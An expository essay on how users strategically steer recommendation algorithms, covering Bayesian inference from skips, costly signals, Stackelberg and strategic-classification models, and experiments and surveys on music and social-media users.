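# How users steer algorithms that learn from them, and when costly signals reveal what they want

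## What changes when people know an algorithm is learning from them

Music services, video feeds and chatbots record what a person plays, skips or lingers over, and use that record to choose what to offer next. People who know this sometimes skip a song they like, or sit through a video that bores them, in the hope of getting a better selection later. Economists and computer scientists study such behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

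Suppose someone plays music at work through a service that can choose calm music, which helps, or a singer the user loves, who is distracting. A session with the singer is worth 0.8 to the user overall, and a session of calm music is worth 1, but the user listens to the singer for ten minutes and the calm music for only five. A service that treats minutes as a measure of liking will rate the singer twice as highly and play her more often, and the additional long sessions will seem to confirm its rating. Shirali (2025) uses this situation in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* to ask how far ahead a user must plan to redirect such a service.

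The algorithm in the example is a learner, meaning that it updates an estimate of the user from the user's behaviour and chooses what to show next. It observes engagement, such as clicks or time spent, and often tries to maximise it. It tries to infer the user's type, which in game theory means the facts about a person that only that person knows, above all their preferences. A type can be as short-lived as a mood. The same listener may want calm music at eleven in the morning and the singer at nine in the evening, and Shirali counts that as two types.

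Users also differ in how they respond to an algorithm that learns from them. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call users naive if they do whatever benefits them most right now, without considering what the algorithm will infer, and strategic if they take into account how their present behaviour changes what it does later. A naive user would behave the same way under any algorithm, so skipping a song reflects only their opinion of it. A strategic user's skip reflects both their opinion of the song and an attempt to influence the algorithm, but an observer can't distinguish it from a naive user's skip.

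### Long stays and unhappy users

Even when users aren't acting strategically, what they do can differ from what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the service to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, assuming the guest loves chips, but the guest was hoping somebody would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill. The host is relying on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. This assumption fails when people have inconsistent preferences, meaning that they do one thing on impulse and value another on reflection.

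To model this, Kleinberg and colleagues split the user in two. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the item does not, the decision passes to system 2, which is deliberate and looks ahead. Let v be the average worth of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts, and W the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Each item hooks system 1 with probability p. Then

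expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part after that, when the user gains nothing and still loses W per item.

If v = 2 and W = 1, a user with q = 8/9 and p = 0 views nine items in an average session and comes out 9 ahead. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, the average session is also nine items, but the user wanted only five of them and comes out 1 ahead. A service cannot distinguish these cases from session length alone. If the service makes its content more compulsive in the second case, engagement rises at first, but once p passes 5/6, the expected benefit turns negative and the user stops coming. This can happen even though the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, because it interprets their behaviour the way the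 host does.

Systems 1 and 2 are modelling terms and don't refer to parts of the brain. Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, apologises for the words and calls the systems "fictitious characters". Kleinberg and colleagues chose the labels because they are evocative, and set the psychological associations aside. Their model still contains a value judgement, since it treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. One could object that impulsive pleasure is still pleasure, since the user at work gets 0.8 from the singer.

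### What one skip teaches the learner

A learner can do better than counting minutes if it compares how different types of user would behave. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a probability for each type, multiplies it by how likely that type was to do what the user just did, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

Say the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user prefers b. Users who prefer b skip the singer with probability 0.6, and other users skip her with probability 0.1. The singer comes on and the user skips. The new probability that the user prefers b is

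(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

A user who prefers b is six times as likely to skip as one who doesn't, so the skip raises the odds that this user prefers b from even to six to one. If the user had listened instead, the probability that they prefer b would have fallen to 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31.

This matters even for a learner that maximizes only minutes. Suppose every user who accepts the singer stays ten minutes, and every user accepts the calm music (b) and stays five. Someone who prefers b accepts the singer four times in ten, so offering her yields four minutes on average, compared with nine for anyone else. If the probability that the user prefers b is 0.5, offering the singer yields an expected 6.5 minutes against 5 for the calm music, so a learner that considers only the next item plays her. After one skip, the expected time from offering her falls to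 about 4.7 minutes, and the learner switches to the calm music, though its objective has not changed.

The learner switches once the probability that a user prefers b passes 0.8. The number of skips this takes depends on how common that preference is among other users. If only one user in ten prefers b, the learner starts at 0.1. One skip raises the probability to 0.4 and a second raises it to exactly 0.8, so the user has to skip a third time.

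The weak point in this inference is that the learner needs accurate skip rates for each type, here 0.6 and 0.1, and strategic users can change how often they skip. If the singer's fans also skipped her six times in ten, a skip would carry no information and the probability would not change. If everyone were naive, nobody would skip, because 0.8 is better than nothing, and the learner would never get the evidence it needs.

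### Commitment and patience

A user who skips the singer once may have been answering the phone, but if the user skips her six times in ten, week after week, that is a policy, and a learner with enough data can respond to it as a whole. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the user) commits to a strategy and a follower (the algorithm) responds as well as it can. Committing means deciding in advance how to act and then sticking to it, which takes some resolve here because when the song starts, listening is worth 0.8 and skipping is worth nothing. The algorithm must also be able to detect the policy, or the policy won't change what the algorithm does.

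Either the users or the platform can move first. Shirali has the users do so, while in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) the platform fixes its recommendation rule and the users adapt to it. Many users report curating their feeds on purpose.

Whoever leads, steering means giving something up now for something better later, so the models represent a user's patience with a discount factor. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), is roughly the number of steps a user plans ahead.

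| Discount factor | Worth today of a reward of 1 in five steps | In ten steps | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 5 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 10 steps |

The horizon also equals the total discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step, starting now and continuing forever. In both rows, about a third of that total comes from beyond the horizon, so the horizon is not a hard cut-off. The user at work gives up a reward of 0.8 immediately by skipping the singer. If the skip succeeds, each later step brings 1 instead of 0.8. A user who values future rewards as much as present ones recovers the loss after four such steps. Recovery takes longer if the user discounts the future, and a very impatient user never recovers the loss.

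Some models don't discount future payoffs. Cen and colleagues model a strategic user who maximises long-run payoff, reasoning that people think about how a platform uses their data but give little thought to when.

### Skipping, telling and paying

So far the user has communicated only by consuming or refusing songs, and playing a song gives both enjoyment and evidence. The user could instead say "calm music while I work", in a search box or to a chatbot. Game theorists call this cheap talk. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the message, so sending it has no direct cost. Or the service could offer a small button for registering disinterest. Pressing it takes a moment and gives no enjoyment, which makes it a costly signal, but the user can send it without having to refuse the song.

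Users can often just say what they want. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, observes that signals are not very complicated when both sides have the same incentives and understand that they want to exchange accurate information. A service that wants the user to get some work done can take the user's request at face value.

A service that maximises listening time may doubt what users say they want, but it could also believe them and still not act on it. Suppose users prefer calm music but listen for ten minutes whenever the service plays a certain singer whose music isn't calm. Knowing their preference gives the service no reason to stop playing her. Refusing to listen does, because the service then loses those minutes.

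Refusing is also costly, because the user gives up a song worth 0.8. The skip is therefore a costly signal, meaning an observable action that costs its sender something and can help the learner infer the sender's type. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence's definition of cost includes time and psychological strain as well as money, so it can also cover a forgone pleasure.

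### Steering that helps the learner and steering that hurts it

Some users who adjust their behaviour are gaming the system. An applicant who rearranges their finances to look creditworthy wants the loan whether or not they can repay it, and the lender loses by the deception. But Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, distinguish predictions about people, such as loan decisions, from predictions for people, such as recommendations and search results, where users and the system's operator both want the prediction to be correct. Their formal test is whether some prediction rule performs at least as well on users' adjusted behaviour as the best available rule does on their unadjusted behaviour. If one does, the operator should explain to users how the system works so that they can adjust more effectively, whereas a lender has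 less reason to be so open.

Cen and colleagues give an example of helpful strategic behaviour. A viewer likes horror films and a handful of comedies, but the platform sorts viewers into only three types: those who click on horror, on comedy, or on anything. If the viewer clicks on everything they like, the platform classes them as the third type and serves half comedy, most of which they dislike. If they skip the few comedies they would have enjoyed, the platform serves horror. This is better for the viewer and for the platform, which gets more clicks. However, the platform's data no longer shows that the viewer likes some comedies, which will mislead it if it changes its algorithm. Haupt and colleagues add that strategic behaviour can hurt users even when the platform shares their interests completely, for instance when they skip popular things they like so as not to look like everybody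 else.

The skip at work could help or hurt the service, depending on how it earns money. If it earns money from subscribers who want to concentrate, the skip is useful information. If it earns by the minute, it loses five minutes of paid listening each time a user switches to calm music from a singer they would have accepted. The user's action and motive are the same in both cases, and only the learner's objective differs.

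Where interests diverge, talk is least reliable and a costly signal looks most attractive as proof. But sending a costly signal doesn't by itself prove anything. Spence shows that education cannot distinguish applicants unless it is less costly for the productive ones; otherwise everyone facing the same wages acquires the same amount. Pressing a button takes about the same effort for every listener, so it can only reveal differences in what they stand to gain. Skipping the singer is harder to interpret, because users who enjoy her more give up more by skipping, and what they gain depends on how patiently they plan. A listener who never skips may prefer the singer, or may prefer calm music but be too impatient to hold out for it. When does a costly signal reveal what a person wants rather than just what they can easily give up?

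## Testing whether users adapt their behaviour to the algorithm

Whether a skipped song can reveal what a listener wants matters only if listeners really do skip songs to show what they want. A music service can't find this out from its own records, which don't show how much listeners enjoy the songs they skip. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because the service plays something else after a few skips, and from then on the songs and the listener's behaviour change together.

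Even a randomised experiment on a live platform can fail to show whether users adapt their behaviour to the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign to promote social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from their behaviour and changed their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment links the lasting change to the recommender's learning, but the result could have been the same if every user had been naive, because a recommender adapts to behaviour whatever the motive behind it.

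In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) test for adaptation without needing to know what each person likes. They keep the music the same and change only what people believe about the algorithm. In the earlier theory of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, these beliefs don't affect how naive users behave, so if behaviour changes, people are adapting to the algorithm.

### The music-player experiment

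The team built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. They dropped 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average. That left 657, though the main regressions list 660. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions, the first a warm-up. The player picked songs at random from a bank of chart music in 16 genres, regardless of what anyone clicked.

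The groups differed only in the instructions they received. At the start, some participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The others read that the study's purpose was to find out what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing about how it learned. Combining the two sets of instructions gave six groups in a 3-by-2 design.

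The table shows how behaviour in the second session changed, with standard errors in brackets. In the first two columns of results, the comparison group is people who learned nothing about the algorithm. The last column compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't.

| Outcome | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts | Promised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
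| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Skips within five seconds | no significant change | no significant change | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Other clicks on the player | no significant change | no significant change | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average listening time per song (log) | no significant change | no significant change | −0.2 (0.1) |
| Spread of listening times (log) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 (0.1) |

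People who were told that likes count rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who were told that listening time counts. The second group was told nothing about likes, but they seem to have inferred that the buttons mattered less and so used them less. This suggests that people ordinarily press "like" partly because they expect an algorithm to use the information. Among those told that listening time counts, 23% used the buttons once or not at all, compared with 15% of those told nothing about the algorithm and 4% of those told that likes count.

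Promising people recommendations, by contrast, did not change the share who hardly used the buttons. But 17% of those who expected recommendations pressed the buttons more than 20 times, compared with 6% of those who did not expect any.

The results on listening time are weak. A strategic user who believes that listening time counts should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, so their listening times should spread out. The spread did increase, but the change was not significant at the usual 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. Cen and colleagues overstate the result when they later defend their findings by citing a change in this measure as significant. Among people who expected recommendations, the spread shrank because they hurried through everything, and their average time per song fell by about 18%.

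This matters for the listener at work, who signals by giving up a song. The clearest effects in the experiment are on button presses, which require giving up almost nothing. The extra skips may not be sacrifices either, since somebody flicking through random chart songs may not enjoy the ones they skip.

### Strategy, attention or helpfulness

Participants in a study sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, a problem known as experimenter demand. The group that was told likes count, and then pressed "like" more, is the most exposed to this problem. Cen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that demand can't explain their results. Each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they couldn't easily guess the comparison. People also changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned, as the listening-time group did with the like button.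 And younger and older participants reacted differently. The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker, since two groups can both want to please the researchers and go about it differently.

A bigger worry is that people who expect personal recommendations, and know they will have to give feedback on them, may pay closer attention and therefore click more. The "other clicks" in the table include pausing, going back and jumping around within a song. The instructions never mentioned these actions, so their increase is evidence against experimenter demand, but closer attention would also increase them.

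Participants read about the recommendations before the warm-up session, so there is no record of how they behaved without the promise, which adds some uncertainty. If the regressions adjust for warm-up behaviour, only the effect on likes and dislikes remains significant at 5%. Cen and colleagues rightly reject this adjustment because it removes part of the effect they want to measure. Still, only the effect on likes and dislikes is clear with or without the adjustment.

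Combining the two kinds of instruction gives a result that is awkward for the theory, because the description of the algorithm affected people about equally whether or not they expected recommendations. Under the theory, it should have mattered mainly to those who did, since they would have to live with what the algorithm learned. Telling people that listening time counts reduced likes and dislikes by 0.39 on a log scale, averaged over the two groups. If the whole reduction had come from people who expected recommendations, the effect would have differed between the groups by twice that amount, or 0.78. The estimated difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.20.

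Cen and colleagues point out that some people with nothing to gain may adjust their behaviour out of habit, having done so for years on Spotify. Others may have been trying to help. Participants had read that the study wanted to learn what people like, and a cooperative person who hears that the algorithm goes by listening time has little reason to keep pressing "like". That person is adapting to the algorithm, but not to improve their own future songs, however patient they are. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but weaker evidence that people change their behaviour to get better recommendations.

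The subgroup results give the second claim a little support. The promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for everyone else. If users act strategically, frequent users should respond more because they have more to gain from good recommendations, but they are also more practised with the buttons. People under 35 responded to the promise with 5.6 extra fast skips, compared with 1.3 for older people, who added more likes and other clicks instead. The group differences in likes and dislikes and in fast skips both have p = 0.03, and they are the only two of six such comparisons that are significant at the 5% level.

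The researchers had planned to study slightly different subgroups, people under 25 and TikTok users. But only 72 participants were under 25, and the researchers left the TikTok question out of the survey by mistake.

### What people report doing

The other way to find out whether people steer is to ask them. Before building their theory of strategic consumption, Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nearly 60% said they actively curated their feeds. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" category to the end, even dull ones, and skipped anything from the wrong categories. Another pressed "like" on animal videos whenever the feed got too dark. Some hid their interests, including one who followed no hikers so that TikTok wouldn't learn of an interest in hiking.

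After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant had given a thumbs-up during the study to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and because the question offered examples of steering, which makes it easy to agree.

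People can also steer an algorithm without noticing or remembering it. In the same study, participants who didn't report changing their behaviour between sessions still pressed the like and dislike buttons about 2 more times when they heard that likes count, and about 3 fewer times when they heard that listening time counts. Asking people whether they steer may therefore miss some steering that an experiment would detect.

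More recent surveys give similar numbers. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 American users in May 2025. Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with something to change their own recommendations, and 62 said they had deliberately avoided interacting for the same reason. The sample is small, and the researchers present the results as preliminary. Thirty-two people said they had tried to influence what others see, a motive the other surveys don't cover. One liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread. A recommender that treats those actions as signs of the user's own taste will misjudge what that user likes.

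In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Most were between 18 and 25. To shape their feeds, 21 had pressed "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 had started a search, and 12 had stopped using the app for a while or switched to another.

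Their reasons would be hard to guess from their clicks. One woman swiped past posts instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, the posts might not reach those who needed them. A platform might interpret her swipe as mild dislike, though she chose it out of concern for other users. Another participant thought she had to keep giving feedback because she believed the platform was testing her by gradually reducing unwanted posts to see if she noticed. Interviews with 34 people can't establish how common such beliefs are or whether the tactics work. But they show that two people with the same tastes may behave differently because they have different theories of how the algorithm works.

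Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put similar questions to 591 people and to their "digital twins". A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to several hundred questions and asked to answer new ones as that person would. The people's answers were consistent with the earlier surveys. On TikTok, 53% said they used likes or similar buttons to get more or less of something, and 51% said they reacted to unwanted content by scrolling past it faster than they otherwise would or by changing how they used other content. On Netflix, the figures were 54% and 31%.

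The twins' answers greatly overstated this strategic behaviour. For Netflix, 99.5% of twins answered that they use the thumbs strategically and 94% that they react strategically to unwanted content. A twin's answers were also little help in predicting those of the person it was modelled on, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.56 on these questions. A researcher who surveyed only twins would conclude that nearly everybody steers the algorithm, but the share among people is closer to half.

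Even the human percentages combine strategic behaviour that gives the learner accurate information with behaviour that misleads it. These surveys count a listener as strategic for pressing "like" on a song they enjoy so as to hear more like it. They also count the listener who liked the Blink-182 song they hated, which misled the learner about that song.

### Measuring patience and direction

None of these studies measures how far ahead people plan, or tests whether they steer towards what they want on reflection. Li and colleagues' interviews come closest to testing the second. Three interviewees had switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, either for privacy or to avoid getting addicted. All three switched it back on because the unpersonalised feed was less relevant and less engaging. One said he had realised that personalisation saved him time, which may have been a considered change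 of mind or a way to justify giving in.

An experiment could do better by recording the reflective preference in advance. The day before a work session, researchers would ask participants what music they want to hear while working. They would use the answer to set the playlist in a few randomly chosen sessions, so that the answer has consequences. In other sessions, participants would choose freely, knowing that nothing they did would affect later songs. Someone who asks for calm music the day before but plays the singer in these free sessions has inconsistent preferences.

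The remaining sessions would measure patience. The player would follow a rule that participants know: skipping the singer now replaces her with calm music for 20 songs, starting after a delay that the researchers vary at random. With the values from the running example, a skip costs 0.8 at once and each replaced song brings a gain of 0.2. If d is the discount factor and the change begins D songs after the skip, then skipping pays when

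0.2 × (d^D + d^(D+1) + … + d^(D+19)) > 0.8

| Effective horizon | Longest delay at which a skip pays | The same, if a skip costs only 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 songs | never pays | 4 songs |
| 10 songs | 7 songs | 14 songs |
| 20 songs | 22 songs | 36 songs |

The delay at which a person stops skipping therefore indicates how far ahead they plan. Researchers could let people hear half the song before skipping, so that they give up less by doing so. This would help distinguish impatient listeners who want calm music from those who prefer the singer. Real listeners won't have values of exactly 0.8 and 1, so the researchers would also have to estimate each person's values, for instance by asking how much money they would accept to go without the singer for one song.

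Two changes would deal with the weaknesses of the music-player experiment. The first is to tell an extra group that their skips shape a stranger's playlist, which would show how much people adapt out of helpfulness. The second is a larger sample. In the 2024 regressions on likes and dislikes, the standard errors on the combined effects are about twice those on the separate effects, so estimating the combined effects as precisely as the separate ones would take about four times as many people, or roughly 2,600.

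Comparing the sessions then shows which way a listener is steering. A listener who asked for calm music the day before is steering towards their reflective preference if they play the singer when skips have no effect but skip her when skips do have an effect. If they instead skip the calm music to get more of the singer, they are steering just as strategically, but towards the impulse.

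## Deciding who commits first: the algorithm or its users

In a laboratory, researchers decide how the music player responds to skips, and participants adapt to it. On a live service, it is harder to tell who is adapting to whom, because the service retrains on what people did last week and people change what they do when they notice what it plays. To predict the outcome, an analyst has to decide which side to treat as committing first, and that choice can change the prediction. Most of the literature assumes that the algorithm commits first.

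### Publishing a rule that people can game

Strategic classification is the standard model of an algorithm that moves first. An institution publishes a rule for sorting people, and the people change their features, at some cost, to get a better decision. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer built one of the first such models in 2011, with spam filters in mind. Most later work uses the version in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). In its example, a school considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because the number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number becomes a much weaker predictor.

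Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f. Contestant has features x, sees the rule, and may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Jury wants decisions that are right for people's original features. Contestant picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

which is the benefit of the decision minus the cost of the change. Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as 1, so acceptance is worth 2. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use 0 and 1, which makes the arithmetic easier.

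Suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the bank wants to lend to everyone who scores 0.4 or more. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 2 per unit, so nobody will raise theirs by more than 0.5. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 0.4, even an applicant who starts at 0 can reach it at a cost of 0.8, and the bank ends up lending to everybody. If it raises the published cut-off by 0.5, to 0.9, an applicant at 0.4 can reach it at a cost of exactly 1, but an applicant at 0.39 would need 1.02 and doesn't try, so the bank lends to exactly the applicants it wanted.

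This burdens the qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues define a rule's social burden as the average minimum that qualified people would each have to spend to be accepted.

| Published cut-off | Lowest original score that gets a loan | Unqualified borrowers, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.42 |

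At 0.9, every applicant who spends anything is qualified, since the others can't gain by trying. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point that people whom the jury could easily have recognised as qualified have to make an extra effort only because others might cheat. Milli and colleagues prove that when costs rise as people move towards better prospects, any rule more accurate than the unshifted cut-off also imposes a higher burden. They recommend that institutions often compromise between accuracy and burden. A disaster-relief agency, for example, can't give aid to everyone who games its rule, but the people who qualify are also those least able to make the effort to prove it.

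The row for 0.65 shows the lowest cut-off that the bank would keep if it could reconsider. At that cut-off, applicants with original scores from 0.15 to 0.65 all end up with exactly 0.65. Half of them are qualified, so the bank gains nothing by rejecting them all. At any lower cut-off, most of the applicants who end up exactly there are unqualified, and a bank that was free to reconsider would reject them. Every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.9 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. Milli and colleagues show that such a range exists quite generally and that a bank that can commit to a cut-off picks the highest in the range, which is best for the bank and worst for qualified applicants.

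The same distinction appears in performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that strategic classification is a special case of it, as *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) identifies the optimal model with the one a Stackelberg leader would choose. In the example, 0.65 is stable but only 0.9 is optimal. A bank that starts at 0.4 and retrains constantly, each time raising its cut-off just enough to shut out a mostly unqualified bunch, never acts as the leader and will stop at 0.65.

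### When costs differ, or the rule is secret

The shift of 0.5 worked because everybody paid 2 per unit. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of scores but pays 4 per unit, perhaps because they have less money or less time. They can raise their scores by only 0.25. A cut-off of 0.9 rejects members of this group whose original scores are between 0.4 and 0.65, about 42% of those who are qualified. A cut-off of 0.65 would admit them, but it would also admit members of the first group with original scores as low as 0.15, so no single cut-off is right for both groups.

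Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same features but every change costs one group κ times as much, that group's burden is also κ times as large. At a cut-off of 0.9, the burdens in the example are 0.42 and 0.83, and the gap widens whenever the bank raises its cut-off. They also examined 301,536 real American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a stricter cut-off would burden them more even if raising a score by one point cost everyone the same. However, the researchers assumed these costs, and the data doesn't show how much anyone gamed their score.

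A bank can't count on avoiding the problem by keeping its cut-off secret, and secrecy can lead it to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, as students do when universities publish last year's admission scores. These applicants still adapt, but to an outdated rule, and their moves become harder to anticipate. In the worst case the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules, so γ = 0.9 gives a factor of ten. In other cases the factor is the number of different starting profiles that can pass for the same one. These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, so secrecy might still help on ordinary data.

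### When people want the right decision

In services such as recommendation, users and the operator both want correct predictions. To model these services, Levanon and Rosenfeld change one term in the objective, so that the user gains from a correct decision instead of a favourable one.

This reverses the advice about cut-offs. Suppose a music service places listeners on a scale from 0 to 1 according to past behaviour, and plays calm music during working hours to everyone at 0.4 or above. Getting the right music is worth 1, and changing one's apparent position costs 2 per unit. A listener at 0.2 who wants calm music moves up to 0.4, at a cost of 0.4, while one who wants the singer stays put. The movement corrects the service's mistakes, so the service has no reason to guard against it. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would increase the cost for listeners who want calm music, and those below 0.4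 would no longer find it worth moving.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a version of this on data about 290 people and 300 coats. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the system would have been right about coats they had already tried. A system trained to expect such adjustments beat a standard one by up to 6.4%, and most of the gain appeared by the time each shopper had tried 12 coats. Both sides did best when the shoppers used the same measure of error as the system. Because the adjustments were simulated, the test shows only what cooperative users could achieve if they behaved as the model assumes.

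This is closer to music at work than the bank is, although the music service counts minutes rather than correct choices. The rule still comes first, as it does in the model by Cen and colleagues. Users in that model have more freedom than users who can only edit some features, because they answer the platform's declared algorithm with a complete plan for how to react to anything it might show. The model assumes that users know the algorithm perfectly.

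### How speed can reverse the order

Ride-share drivers have sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on. The drivers moved first and the algorithm responded. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to argue that which side moves first depends on how often each side updates.

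A spam filter is one example. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it as it is. If it retrains every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, the filter that matters to them is the one that will exist after it has processed the new emails, and the current one hardly matters.

Suppose one side updates a hundred times for each update by the other. The fast side then has time to get close to its best response before the slow side moves again. The slow side therefore observes the results of its choices only after the fast side has responded, which is the position of a Stackelberg leader. The main result of Zrnic and colleagues is that a platform that updates much more slowly than its users ends up at the outcome where the platform leads, and one that updates much faster ends up at the outcome where the users lead. A platform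 that can set its own speed can therefore choose who leads. The proof requires a large gap in speed and users who are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best single fixed choice would have done.

Surprisingly, a platform may prefer to follow its users rather than commit first. Zrnic and colleagues give a formula for a platform that predicts an outcome by linear regression. For example, a single feature could have a true effect of 1, and people who want high predictions could inflate its value by up to 2.

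If the platform leads, it expects everyone to inflate by 2 whatever positive weight it publishes, so it protects itself with a weight of only 0.2. Predictions rise by 0.4, and gaming adds 0.4 to the platform's loss. If the people lead, they have to consider how the platform will react. When they inflate by m, its best weight is 1/(1 + m²), so predictions rise by

m/(1 + m²)

which is largest at m = 1. They stop there, the platform uses a weight of 0.5, predictions rise by 0.5, and gaming adds only 0.25 to the loss. Both sides are better off, and people spend less effort on inflating.

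The example depends on the regression having no constant term. Everyone inflates by the same amount, so a platform that could subtract a constant would cancel the inflation, whoever moved first. A second example, with logistic regression, is less open to this objection because only people who belong in the negative class inflate. Again, neither side does worse when the people move first. In simulations both often did better, though the advantage disappeared when people could inflate only a little or when 90% of them belonged in the positive class.

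*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a leader who can commit to a random mixture of actions gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once. A player may still do better by following than by leading.

Recent work also qualifies the rule that the slower side leads. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) simulated two learning algorithms in a game where both players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Both algorithms started by choosing at random. The faster one settled on its preferred option first, and the slower one, still undecided, adapted to it. The slower algorithm earned 0.36 per turn on average, against 0.70 for the faster one. When the researchers sped up the slower algorithm to match, the two earned about the same.

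So adapting slowly helps a side only if it already has a position to hold, as people with settled listening habits do. New users who are still trying things out may not have one, and an algorithm that learns quickly could shape their habits before they settle.

### One listener and many like them

The leader in Shirali's model is a type of user rather than a single listener, who is tiny compared with a music service. Shirali assumes that the algorithm knows how each type behaves, on the grounds that modern systems have enough data and computing power to work it out. If a type changed its strategy, the algorithm's estimate of its behaviour would therefore change too. The model has several leaders because the singer's fans also influence what the algorithm does by default.

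In the running example, the learner's skip rates, 0.6 for listeners who prefer calm music and 0.1 for everyone else, can only have come from earlier listeners. If half the listeners who prefer calm music start skipping the singer every time, the rate for the whole type rises to 0.8, so each skip is stronger evidence that a listener prefers calm music. The average yield from offering the singer to this type also falls from four minutes to two. If one listener in ten prefers calm music, the learner now switches after two skips instead of three.

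A new listener benefits from this change without having contributed to it. But if that listener alone decides to skip every time, neither rate changes. The newcomer is a follower because they can only respond to the learner's fixed way of interpreting skips. Free-riding has limits, because a listener who never skips looks like a fan and keeps getting the singer.

A long-term user can individually become a leader if the learner estimates each person's habits separately. After playing the singer 100 times, it could estimate a listener's skip rate of 0.6 to within about 0.1. The listener doesn't have to announce anything. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a leader who repeats the same strategy gives a no-regret learner a stable environment, in which the learner ends up playing its best response.

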